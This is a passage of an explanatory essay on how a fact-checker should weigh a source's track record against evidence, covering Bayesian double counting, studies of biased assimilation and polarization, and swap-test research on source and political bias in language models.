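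This failure of debiasing is serious for a fact-checker. If a model has information about A's and B's records but rates the two sources as equally reliable when told to be unbiased, its prior is wrong before it reads any document. Encouraging models to distinguish between groups doesn't solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the models made both appropriate and inappropriate distinctions more often.

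Low scores on the normative benchmarks are harder to interpret. The affirmative action questions ask whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and "no effort is needed for either group" counts as wrong when the group is underrepresented. A model that reports the employment figures correctly could still give that answer, as many people would. Wang and colleagues accept that people may disagree with the values in these benchmarks and let users choose the ones that suit them. Some benchmarks are also less varied than their number of questions suggests. The legal one has only 66 separate scenarios that require a distinction, which the researchers reworded to reach 1,000 questions.

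### Equal treatment as a shortcut

A model might fail these questions because it doesn't detect relevant differences between groups, or because it detects them but answers as if they didn't matter. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second explanation. It borrows an idea from the psychology of judgment, that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Here the hard question is whether a group difference matters in a particular case and, if so, what follows. A model that defaults to treating everyone the same is answering an easier question, which requires no knowledge of the case.

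If this is right, separating the two parts of the hard question should help. The researchers' two-stage method gives the model two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about arranging inequalities to benefit the worst off. The model first selects which principle applies, and the researchers treat selecting the second as a judgment that the group matters. The model then answers the original question.

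The researchers tested ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on the four normative benchmarks. For each combination of model and benchmark, they compared the two-stage method with four others: asking directly, asking the model to reconsider its answer, supplying the two principles without the first stage, and showing the model two solved examples from the same benchmark. The two-stage method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations. Asking the model to reconsider often made results worse, even when the researchers only repeated the question, so a second attempt alone is not enough to improve them.

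The gains look less impressive when we include the questions where groups should be treated alike. These are averages across the ten models, where the number before each arrow is the result of asking directly and the number after it is the two-stage result.

| Benchmark | Difference awareness | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% → 52% | 29% → 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% → 53% | 60% → 72% |
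| Affirmative action | 57% → 85% | 55% → 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% → 54% | 65% → 64% |

On the first two benchmarks, the models improved. On the other two, they made more correct distinctions but also more incorrect ones, and the effects canceled out. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna's difference awareness on affirmative action rose from 77% to 90%, but its accuracy on the questions that called for equal treatment fell from 44% to 14%.

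Much of this came from the first stage. Half of the affirmative action questions call for a distinction, but five of the ten models classified all of them that way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut has moved to the first stage. When they supplied the correct answer to that stage, average accuracy rose to 77% on affirmative action and 76% on cultural appropriation. So on these two benchmarks the models could often use a relevant difference when told it was relevant, but were poor at identifying when a difference was relevant. On the two benchmarks about harm, supplying the right or wrong answer to the first stage made much less difference.

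The researchers also looked for the shortcut inside seven of the models, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They gave each model the same question with each of the two first-stage answers and recorded which of its artificial neurons responded differently. Switching off the neurons associated with equal treatment lowered accuracy on equal-treatment questions by about 20 percentage points, while switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.4 points. When the models answered directly, the equal-treatment neurons were the more active set in over 70% of scenarios for six of the seven models.

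These findings support the claim that equal treatment is the default in most of these models. They are weaker evidence that it is a shortcut, since a model could lean towards equal treatment because its developers trained it to. The two versions of each prompt used to find the neurons differed in a single word, "liberty" or "difference", so some of the neurons may respond to the word more than to the principle. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning first made a large difference in Filbry and colleagues' tests, so the default may be weaker in ordinary use.

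People also seem less attached to the equal answer after they have estimated a base rate and weighed the evidence. When the surgery question came first, 93% gave the equal answer, but only 79% did when it followed the pilot task, which required both steps. The average rating of the speaker was 2.28 in the first group and 3.29 in the second. The two groups were different samples, but Cao and colleagues also attribute the weaker effect to the pilot task, which drew attention to base rates.

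In the pilot task, people answered factual questions, whereas in the two-stage method, models choose a moral principle. A fact-checking system would need a version closer to the pilot task. The model could first estimate what share of B's claims are true, then decide whether the document makes B's record irrelevant, and only then judge how likely the claim is to be true. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show whether this would work, because they left out the descriptive benchmarks on the grounds that a wrong factual answer could simply mean the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Testers could avoid this problem by asking for the fact separately, or supplying it, before asking for the judgment.

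## When a prior may change how evidence is weighed

So far, a document has multiplied the odds of a claim by 9 whether A or B made the claim, and B's poor record has counted only once, in the prior. Many careful fact-checkers would also examine B's document more strictly, because a document supporting an improbable claim seems more likely to be forged or misread. This is sometimes justified, but sometimes it counts the same doubt twice.

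### Hume on miracles

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In Bayesian terms, testimony makes a claim more likely true than false only if its likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against the claim. Suppose the odds against a miracle are a million to one, and a witness asserts 99.9% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones. Her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 999, which raises the probability of the miracle from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

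On this reading, Hume treats the witness no more harshly than anyone else. But he also wrote that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is. This follows from Bayes' rule if he meant that we should be less sure of the conclusion, but if he meant that the likelihood ratio itself shrinks, he needed a further reason, because improbability alone doesn't shrink it.

Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes' theorem after Bayes died, replied to Hume that we believe improbable reports all the time, such as a newspaper's report of which lottery ticket won. Suppose there are a million tickets, and the newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. The odds against any particular ticket winning are almost a million to one. But a mistaken report could give any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it is very unlikely to give that ticket's number.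 The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, which outweighs the odds against the ticket and makes the report 99% likely to be right. An improbable claim casts doubt on its source only if a bad source would be fairly likely to make that particular claim.

### A witness who may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and later the psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues, studied models in which a judge is unsure about both a claim and its source. In a simple version, a witness is equally likely to be informative or a guesser. An informative witness asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and denies the rest. A guesser asserts half of each. The fact-checker doesn't know which kind she is dealing with, so she averages over both:

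P(asserts | T) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

P(asserts | F) = ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3

The likelihood ratio is 7/3, whatever the claim's prior. If the witness asserts a claim with a prior of 10%, the claim's odds rise from 1/9 to 7/27, a probability of 20.6%.

She also learns something about the witness from the assertion. Here is what happens with 1,000 such claims, half put to informative witnesses and half to guessers.

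| Witness | True claims asserted | False claims asserted | All assertions | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 45 | 45 | 90 | 50% |
| Guesser | 25 | 225 | 250 | 10% |
| Both | 70 | 270 | 340 | 20.6% |

Only 90 of the 340 assertions come from informative witnesses, so her trust in this witness should fall from 50% to 26.5%. This happens because most claims with a 10% prior are false, and guessers assert false claims much more often than informative witnesses do.

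If she now discounted the testimony because it probably came from a guesser, she would be double counting, since the first calculation already allowed for guessers. If she returned to the 10% prior and recalculated with her new trust of 26.5%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 2.33 to 1.54 and the posterior to 14.6%, even though 20.6% of these assertions are true. Repeating the step would give 11.8%, and further repetitions would move the posterior back towards the 10% prior.

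Her lower trust in the witness comes from the update, so she can't use it as a second reason to doubt the same statement, but she can use it to weigh his next claim. If that claim is unrelated to the first, his word now has a likelihood ratio of only 1.54. She should also trust him more again if new evidence supports him. If a second, independent witness of the same kind supports the first claim, its probability rises to 38% and her trust in the first witness recovers to 35%. If the claim proves true, her trust in him rises to 64%, higher than it was before he spoke.

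Someone who gave the claim a prior of 90% would raise their trust in the witness to 62% after hearing him. So a believer and a skeptic can reasonably disagree about how much to trust the witness after the same statement, while agreeing that it multiplies the claim's odds by 7/3.

### Believers and skeptics read the same studies

The best-known experiment on this subject appears in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighboring states, and the other compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half the students, the researchers swapped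 which method went with which finding, so neither finding always had the better method.

Students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. This tendency to rate evidence more favorably when it agrees with one's views is called biased assimilation. MacCoun's (1998) review, *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives an example from the students' comments. One supporter, who read that the comparison had found deterrence, praised the researchers' careful selection of states. Another, who read that the same method had found none, complained of too many flaws in how they had picked the states.

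The students also reported how each study had changed their belief in deterrence, first after seeing only its results and again after reading about its methods, along with criticisms and replies.

| Reported change in belief that the death penalty deters | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study for deterrence, results only | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Study against deterrence, results only | −0.9 | −1.6 |
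| Study for deterrence, with methods and criticisms | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Study against deterrence, with methods and criticisms | +0.7 | −0.8 |

At first, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. Once they had material they could use to criticize the studies, each group reported that the unwelcome study had strengthened its original view. Discounting the study would not explain this, because even a worthless study should leave a belief unchanged. The shift might be reasonable if a weak study suggested that the other side had a weak case, but these two studies were poor grounds for that conclusion because an experimenter chose them. Overall, the groups reported moving further apart, which psychologists call polarization.

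Lord and colleagues thought that someone with good grounds for a belief can reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it, so they did not blame the students for doubting the study that surprised them. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, they wrote that the students' mistake was to use the evidence to strengthen "the very theory or belief that initially 'justified' the processing bias".

The witness model shows how much this mistake can matter. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters, and each study is as likely to be informative as to be a guess. The likelihood ratios of the two studies are 7/3 and 3/7, which cancel out, so she should remain at 80%. She can fairly give the study she agrees with a 60% chance of being informative, and the other a 34% chance. But if she then weighs the studies again using those figures, she ends up at 87%. An opponent who started at 20% and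 did the same would end up at 13%, so double counting alone is enough to polarize them.

Later research supports biased assimilation better than polarization. MacCoun judged the evidence for biased assimilation strong and the evidence for polarization weak, partly because several studies found polarization only when people reported their own change of mind. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that people occasionally polarize after reading mixed evidence. Polarization was just as common among people who wrote or talked about the topic instead of reading studies.

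Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the original experiment online with 118 people and got very similar ratings and even larger reported changes. But everyone in that design reads the same mixed evidence, so there is no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Guess and Coppock also point out that people can learn from a study they rate poorly. Harsh ratings are therefore weak evidence that someone has refused to update.

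### Scientists as judges of research

Scientists show biased assimilation too. In the first of two experiments he reported in 1993, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favorably, especially if the beliefs were strong. Because Koehler had created the beliefs, long-standing political loyalties can't fully explain the effect.

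In the second, he sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes the materials, which reported an invented telepathy experiment with a positive or negative result. The quality of the experiment also varied. In some versions, for example, the judges knew which answers were correct. Both groups rated the experiment higher when they agreed with its result. This effect was larger among the skeptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. But in their written comments, the skeptics criticized the good experiment less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally.

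Some of this is legitimate by the reasoning in the witness model. A skeptic who reads that telepathy worked has grounds to suspect a mistake somewhere, even if she can't find one. But the result should not change her opinion of features she can check herself, such as whether the judges knew the answers. A single rating of overall quality combines her suspicion of hidden mistakes with her opinion of those visible features, so we can't tell from Koehler's results how much of the effect was unjustified.

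MacCoun makes a similar distinction. Two judges can reach different verdicts without bias if they start from different priors, or if they set different acceptance thresholds because they fear different mistakes. Neither difference justifies disagreeing about the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Under the witness model, however, they could also justifiably disagree about that ratio if they started with different information about the source.

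### Whether polarization can be rational

Thomas Kelly thinks Lord and colleagues were too lenient. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, he objects that if we give less weight to evidence against what we already believe, our conclusions will depend on the order in which we receive the evidence. Two people who have seen the same data would then reach different conclusions just because they read the studies in a different order.

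This objection is right about double counting. Suppose a judge starts at 50%, hears one witness assert a claim and another deny it, and discounts each a second time as described above. She ends at 54% if she hears the assertion first and 46% if she hears the denial first. A judge who updates correctly ends at 50% in either order. When the second witness speaks, this judge also trusts him less than the first, because he contradicts what she has just come to believe, but she ends up trusting them equally. So a judge can infer from a surprising result that a study may be flawed without the order of the evidence affecting her conclusion, as long as she makes that inference as part of the update.

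Polarization can also occur without double counting. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two people, Alice and Bob, who follow Bayes' rule exactly. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and 80% sure that most experts believe it doesn't. Bob holds the opposite views. Both think a study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct conclusion if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if the experts are wrong, because their bias would affect the study.

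Alice and Bob then read one study on each side. Two studies disagree 50% of the time if research is no better than a coin flip, but only 18% of the time if it is good. The disagreement therefore suggests that the experts are wrong. For Alice, this is further evidence that the death penalty deters, so her probability that it does rises from 80% to 88%. For Bob, it is further evidence that the death penalty doesn't deter, so his probability falls from 20% to 12%.

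Alice ends up at 88%, almost the same as the double-counting supporter's 87%. Their final opinions don't show which of them reasoned correctly, so we would need to examine the steps each took.

In a second model from Jern and colleagues, people expect the effect of the death penalty to be anything from very weak to very strong. They read one study that found a very weak effect and one that found a very strong effect. Together, the two studies make a moderate effect less likely. Alice already thought a very strong effect much more probable than a very weak one, so she goes from 80% to 85%. Jern and colleagues also prove that two people who agree on how the evidence works can't polarize if their background beliefs affect what they expect to see only through the claim. For them to polarize, something else, such as the experts' reliability, has to affect the evidence other than through the claim.

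They conclude only that the experiment can't rule out that the Stanford students thought this way. Benoît and Dubra, in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence. According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, ideally rational people can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

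In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst objects that these accounts don't explain polarization that people can predict. A Bayesian's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. In the witness example, there is a 34% chance that the witness will assert the claim, which would raise the fact-checker's confidence to 20.6%, and a 66% chance that he will deny it, which would lower her confidence to 4.5%. The weighted average is 10%, her prior. A double-counting fact-checker would end up at 14.6% or 3.6%, which average 7.3% with the same weights. She could therefore predict, before the witness spoke, that listening to him would on average lower her confidence in the claim.

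Alice can't make such a prediction, because two studies that agreed would, on average, have lowered her confidence. But many people can guess which way their politics will drift if they move to a certain town or join a certain group. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst still thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but he has to give up some standard Bayesian assumptions to defend that view. For a fact-checker who accepts those assumptions, a predictable drift in her opinion of B is a sign that something has gone wrong.

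### Unequal searches for flaws

A judge can give every piece of evidence its correct weight and still be biased if she looks harder for flaws on one side. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs and raised more objections to those arguments. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, report that people argued against opposing views on affirmative action and gun control but accepted supporting arguments uncritically.

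Experts do this as well. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent specialists in behavior modification versions of a research paper to review, with the same method but different results. Reviewers rated the method more highly when they liked the results. Those who disliked the results were also significantly more likely to notice a relevant typographical error that Mahoney had made by accident.

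The reviewers who noticed the error were right, since it was there. Kelly makes this point with two versions of an exchange in which Socrates argues that people have immortal souls and Cebes doubts it. In one version, Cebes replies that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the other, his doubt leads him to study the argument closely until he finds a word that changes its meaning partway through. The first reply is dogmatic, because Cebes would reject any argument in the same way. The second is legitimate, and the mistake he found would be just as serious if a believer had found it.

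A list of real flaws can still be misleading. Suppose A and B each send the fact-checker 100 documents, and 30 in each set have a serious flaw. She reads B's documents carefully, which catches 90% of the flaws, and skims A's, which catches 30%.

| | Source A, skimmed | Source B, read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 9 | 27 |
| Documents she keeps | 91 | 73 |
| Flawed documents among those kept | 21 (23%) | 3 (4%) |

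Each flaw she found is real, but B now looks three times as careless as A when the two are equally careless. If she lowers B's prior, she will probably read B's next documents even more carefully and find still more flaws. She will also trust A's remaining documents too much. To correct this, she could divide the number of flaws she found in each source by the share she expects to catch, which gives 30 for both. She could also give less weight to finding no flaws when she has only skimmed.

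People also search harder for alternative explanations when evidence goes against their beliefs. In Kelly's example, a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor. Someone who believes in deterrence accepts it as the explanation, while someone who doubts it looks for another. If she finds a good one, the figures support deterrence less strongly for her. Kelly thinks both may be responding reasonably to the explanations they know about. Over time, though, they will find fewer alternatives to explanations that fit what they already believe.

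Kelly doesn't think this practice is always wrong. Scientists spend more time on results that don't fit their theories than on results that do, and science would probably go worse if they didn't. He also allows that people who don't know about their uneven habits can reasonably hold the beliefs that result. But people who do know about these habits should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from them. By that standard, a fact-checker who knows she reads B's documents more carefully has no excuse for ignoring that difference.

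Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. According to MacCoun, Lord and colleagues found in a later experiment that biased assimilation persisted when people were asked to be unbiased, but not when they were asked how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result. Someone who has just found a flaw in B's document could ask whether she would have noticed the same flaw in A's.

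### When harsher scrutiny is fair

Sometimes a judge has good reasons to examine one side's evidence more closely. The simplest is that she has limited time. Kelly points out that how long you spend on an argument can depend on practical matters, such as whether you have a flight to catch, while how confident you should be depends on the evidence. A tenth of A's documented claims are false, compared with half of B's, so an hour spent checking B's claims will usually uncover more false ones than an hour spent checking A's. That justifies spending more time on B's, provided she allows for the difference in checking when she compares what she found.

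Another reason is that some kinds of claim attract unreliable witnesses. Suppose a magazine pays for stories about ghosts, and past cases show that only a quarter of the people who come forward are informative. The likelihood ratio of their testimony is then 1.5 instead of 7/3, and a claim with a 10% prior rises only to 14.3%. This is almost the same as the 14.6% that the double-counting fact-checker reached, but here it is correct because the judge's lower trust comes from separate information about the witnesses, which she had before she heard the claim. If her only reason for distrusting them were that ghosts are improbable, she would be counting that improbability twice.

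Evidence also deserves less weight when an interested party has selected it. Kelly imagines someone whose only information about Leopold comes from an acquaintance who passes on everything bad about him and hides everything good. The listener isn't unreasonable to think badly of Leopold at first, but he should change his mind when he learns that the acquaintance has been hiding the good.

B's publicist could select documents in a similar way. Suppose he can search five independent archives, each with a 90% chance of holding a supporting document if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. He sends the fact-checker one document and doesn't mention the archives where he found nothing. He will almost certainly find a document if the claim is true, but he has a 41% chance of finding one even if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.4 instead of 9, and the probability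 of B's claim rises to only 21% instead of 50%. If A's press office does the same, its documents need the same correction, even though its claims have a better record.

In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) asks whether a result carries the same weight when it supports a researcher's own theory as when it refutes it. If researchers tend to leave unwelcome results unpublished, a published result against their own theory is stronger evidence, because it is less likely to have come from selective reporting. For the same reason, if B publishes a story that damages its own owner, the fact-checker might reasonably give that story more weight than usual.

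## What language models do when only the source or side changes

Researchers often use a swap test, in which they change only the group, source or political side in a prompt and compare the model's answers. Different answers aren't necessarily a mistake, because a claim's source can be a good reason to give the claim more or less weight.

### What a changed answer shows

Suppose a tester shows a model the same claim and document twice, first under A's name and then under B's. The calibrated fact-checker would answer 90% and 50%, so she would fail a test that required equal answers. Her colleague who ignores the source would pass by answering 79% both times, although he would be wrong about both sources.

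A changed answer shows that the label mattered if the change is bigger than repeating the prompt or altering a meaningless detail would produce. It shows bias only if the label carries no information about the question, or if the model gave the label more weight than its information justifies. For example, if B has a worse record than A, but not by enough to justify answers of 90% for A and 25% for B, a model that gave those answers would be biased against B.

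Those two answers don't show where the model went wrong with B. It might have started from the correct prior of 10% and multiplied the odds by only 3 after reading the document, perhaps because it was double counting. Or it might have started from 3.6% and correctly multiplied the odds by 9. A tester could tell which happened by also asking for a probability before showing the document, but most testers ask only once.

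Swap tests also remove the link between source and truth. If a tester puts A's name and then B's name on the same 100 claims, the claims are true equally often under both names. A model that uses the source will score worse than one that ignores it, even if using the source makes it more accurate on real claims. To judge whether a model's ratings shift too much when the name changes, the tester needs to know how often each source's claims are true outside the test.

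### Agreeing with an argument

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, published in *Science Advances*, Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a swap test on OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a model from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner. Each model wrote 50 short statements of the right position on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. Every model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One prompt named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a language model, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the United States.

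The rating measures how strongly models endorse statements that they or similar models wrote. When the prompt named no author, the average rating was above 90% for every pairing of a model with a set of statements. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* presents this as good news about neutrality, but four models can agree because they share a political leaning. All four supported universal access to healthcare, for instance.

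All four models gave lower ratings when told that the author was "a person from China". Deepseek Reasoner's ratings fell the most overall, by 6.2 percentage points. On politics and international relations, its ratings fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2, Mistral's by 4.5 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 2.6.

An author's nationality could be evidence if a statement described conditions in a Chinese newsroom, because someone from China might know more about them. But these statements mostly said what governments ought to do, and the models could read the whole argument. An author who contradicts their own government might even deserve extra credit for sincerity, as B does when it publishes a story that damages its owner.

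The models' explanations suggest that they were judging whether a statement fit its stated author, which wasn't the question they were asked. Deepseek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting publicly funded healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from an American, on the grounds that it didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale think the models assume that people share their government's position, and then evaluate the statement from that position. This fits the results on the environment, where Chinese authorship had no visible effect, but it fits less well with the results on public health, where Chinese authorship lowered ratings.

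The study can't show whether the shift comes from different priors or from giving the argument different weight, because each model gave a single rating. Either way, the shift is a mistake, because where an author comes from doesn't make a policy better or worse. No one can compare the ratings with truth rates either, because most of the statements were opinions.

A press release on the study, carried by the science news service idw, advises people to ask a model the same question with and without the source: "If results change you've likely hit a bias." This is reasonable advice for grading essays, but a fact-checker who followed it would mistake a calibrated model's use of B's record for bias.

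Target-oriented sentiment classification, which rates how a sentence portrays a particular person, is another task in which the label, here the person's name, should not matter. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes a test that put different politicians' names into otherwise identical sentences. Models rated the sentiment as more positive for left-leaning politicians and more negative for far-right ones, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Because only the name changed, how often each politician's claims are true is irrelevant. The test shows that opinions about a person can affect how a model reads a text about them, which would be a problem for fact-checkers that summarize evidence.

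### Factual claims from different posters

Information about the speaker can be evidence for or against a factual claim. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attached invented social media profiles to claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They then changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant.

In October 2026 they gave 800 of these claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None was more doubtful of posters with lower-status jobs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards them, by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, the only difference that remained significant after correcting for testing seven models. They also happened to send the Claude models one set of prompts twice, and 3 or 4% of the verdicts changed, so one changed verdict is weak evidence that a label mattered.

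The researchers also tested a cue that ought to matter. When the profile said that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false, the six models that gave ratings rated the new claim 1.3 to 7 points more likely to be false. Even a 7-point rise is modest. For a claim that started at 50%, it multiplies the odds of falsehood by only 1.3, whereas changing the source from A to B multiplies them by 9.

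A small response could still be right if two false posts barely predict whether the next one is false, or if the model already knows that the claim is true. But the models often didn't know, since their accuracy without a profile ranged from 62 to 79%, where guessing would give 50%. AlDahoul and Zaki didn't measure how often real posters with two false posts post another, or how often cooks and accountants are right, so their test shows which cues the models use but not whether they give those cues the right weight. It also doesn't separate priors from evidence, because the models received no evidence beyond the claim and the profile.

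The researchers compared versions of open models from before and after the later stages of training. One training recipe, Tülu-3, shifted two models' answers toward "false" when the poster had a lower-status job, by less than one percentage point. Meta's own training had no such effect on Llama 3.1 70B, which started from the same base model as one of the two. In the other, OLMo-2 32B, information about the job was equally easy to detect inside the model before and after training, but a low-status job made the earlier version slightly more likely to answer "true" and the later version slightly more likely to answer "false". A tester who detects information about a speaker's group inside a model therefore can't tell from that alone which way it will shift the model's answer.

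### How much a source's word counts

Researchers can test whether models give a source the weight its record deserves by stating that record in the prompt. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) did this in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, using multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They first recorded each model's answer to the question alone. Then they added that a source had chosen a particular wrong option, and described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often models that had answered correctly switched to the source's wrong option.

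| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching answers can be rational, even though it makes Gemma look the most gullible in the last column. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model is 60% sure of one and divides the rest of its confidence equally among the others. If a source that is right 90% of the time names one of those others, and its mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options, that option becomes 79% likely, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the model's original answer is still the most likely, at 44% against 30% for the source's answer.

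Gemma's pattern resembles this calculation. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the source's stated record, which would be correct if it was more than 90% sure of its original answers, but the researchers did not measure its confidence. Qwen followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one, which is hard to defend at any plausible level of confidence.

This design isolates the weight given to evidence better than most, because only the description of the source changes. But the sources always named a wrong option, even the one described as 90% reliable, so a model that trusted the description was bound to lose accuracy. Ravikiran and Vohra say that their results don't establish whether models trusted the sources too much. The same caution applies to the effect of prestige. Models changed 41% of their correct answers when told that "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, compared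 with 12.5% for "most people who saw this question", but the prompts didn't say how accurate either source had been in the past.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts so that models had no prior knowledge of them. They gave 13 open models two equally plausible tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and measured how much the models' answers changed when they added a source to each table. The sources were invented too, so no model could know their track records. Government agencies and newspapers generally had more influence than individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also had more influence.

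Since neither version of the fact started with an advantage, these shifts reflect how much weight the models gave the sources. But invented sources have no track record of accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether a newspaper deserved the preference it got. A government registry is usually a better source for a date of birth than a stranger. Higher circulation is a weaker reason to trust a source, and Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that popularity influenced models more than reliability did.

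Schuster and colleagues could reverse a model's preference between sources by repeating the information from the less credible one. This reversal is a mistake whatever the sources' records are, because a repeated report adds no independent evidence. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

### Impossible statistics among several sources

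A judge who can't check a source's track record can still check its evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six models do this when combining several sources. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated, for example, what share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others, and the researchers varied its support from a bare figure to a sound method with either plausible or impossible statistics. In the customer scenario, the impossible version reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. The interval should be about 3.5 points wide for a sample that size if the company keeps about 75% of its customers.

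When asked to review this claim alone, all six models identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time, but they rarely acted on it in the chat. Across three scenarios, impossible statistics gave the dissenting source about 74% as much extra influence as valid ones did. This was partly because the models didn't recognize some errors. One scenario contained an impossible *p*-value that even the best model caught in only 23% of reviews. But in the customer scenario, the models with readable reasoning questioned the interval in only 12 to 29% of cases, and they often endorsed the source even then.

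Because the claims and their companions are identical, differences in priors can't confuse this test of how models weigh evidence. The test doesn't need truth rates either, since arithmetic shows that the impossible figures deserve no extra credence. But it concerns how a source presents its evidence, and doesn't show whether models check B's figures more strictly than A's.

The researchers then tried warning the models. The most specific warning was a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. The table shows how much the models relied on the dissenting source without and with the checklist. A score of 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources, and 1 means it matched the dissenter.

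| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings make models skeptical of everything instead of more discerning. That seems too pessimistic about the checklist. Three models trusted valid statistics less with it, but the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six. Their conclusion fits a vaguer instruction to check that the numbers were consistent, which clearly widened the gap only for Opus 4.5. Few users could write the checklist, since they would have to know in advance what was wrong.

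### Tests by political side

The effect of political wording is difficult to test because changing the words can also change the claim. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025), in *PolBiX*, tried to avoid this by using pairs of German claims that stated the same facts but replaced a word with a euphemism or a dysphemism (a deliberately harsher term). An English equivalent might be replacing "welfare payments" with "handouts". They asked six models whether each version was true. Judgmental words affected the answers more than political leaning did. A few models showed signs of political bias, and telling them to be objective did not remove it.

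If both versions state the same fact, they are both true or both false, so a judge who can tell whether it is true should give them the same answer. A judge who can't tell might have reason to trust the harsher version less, if people who use loaded language are wrong more often. The study doesn't measure whether they are, or separate that kind of prior from a different reading of the evidence. A model may also be more inclined to judge a claim false simply because it contains insults.

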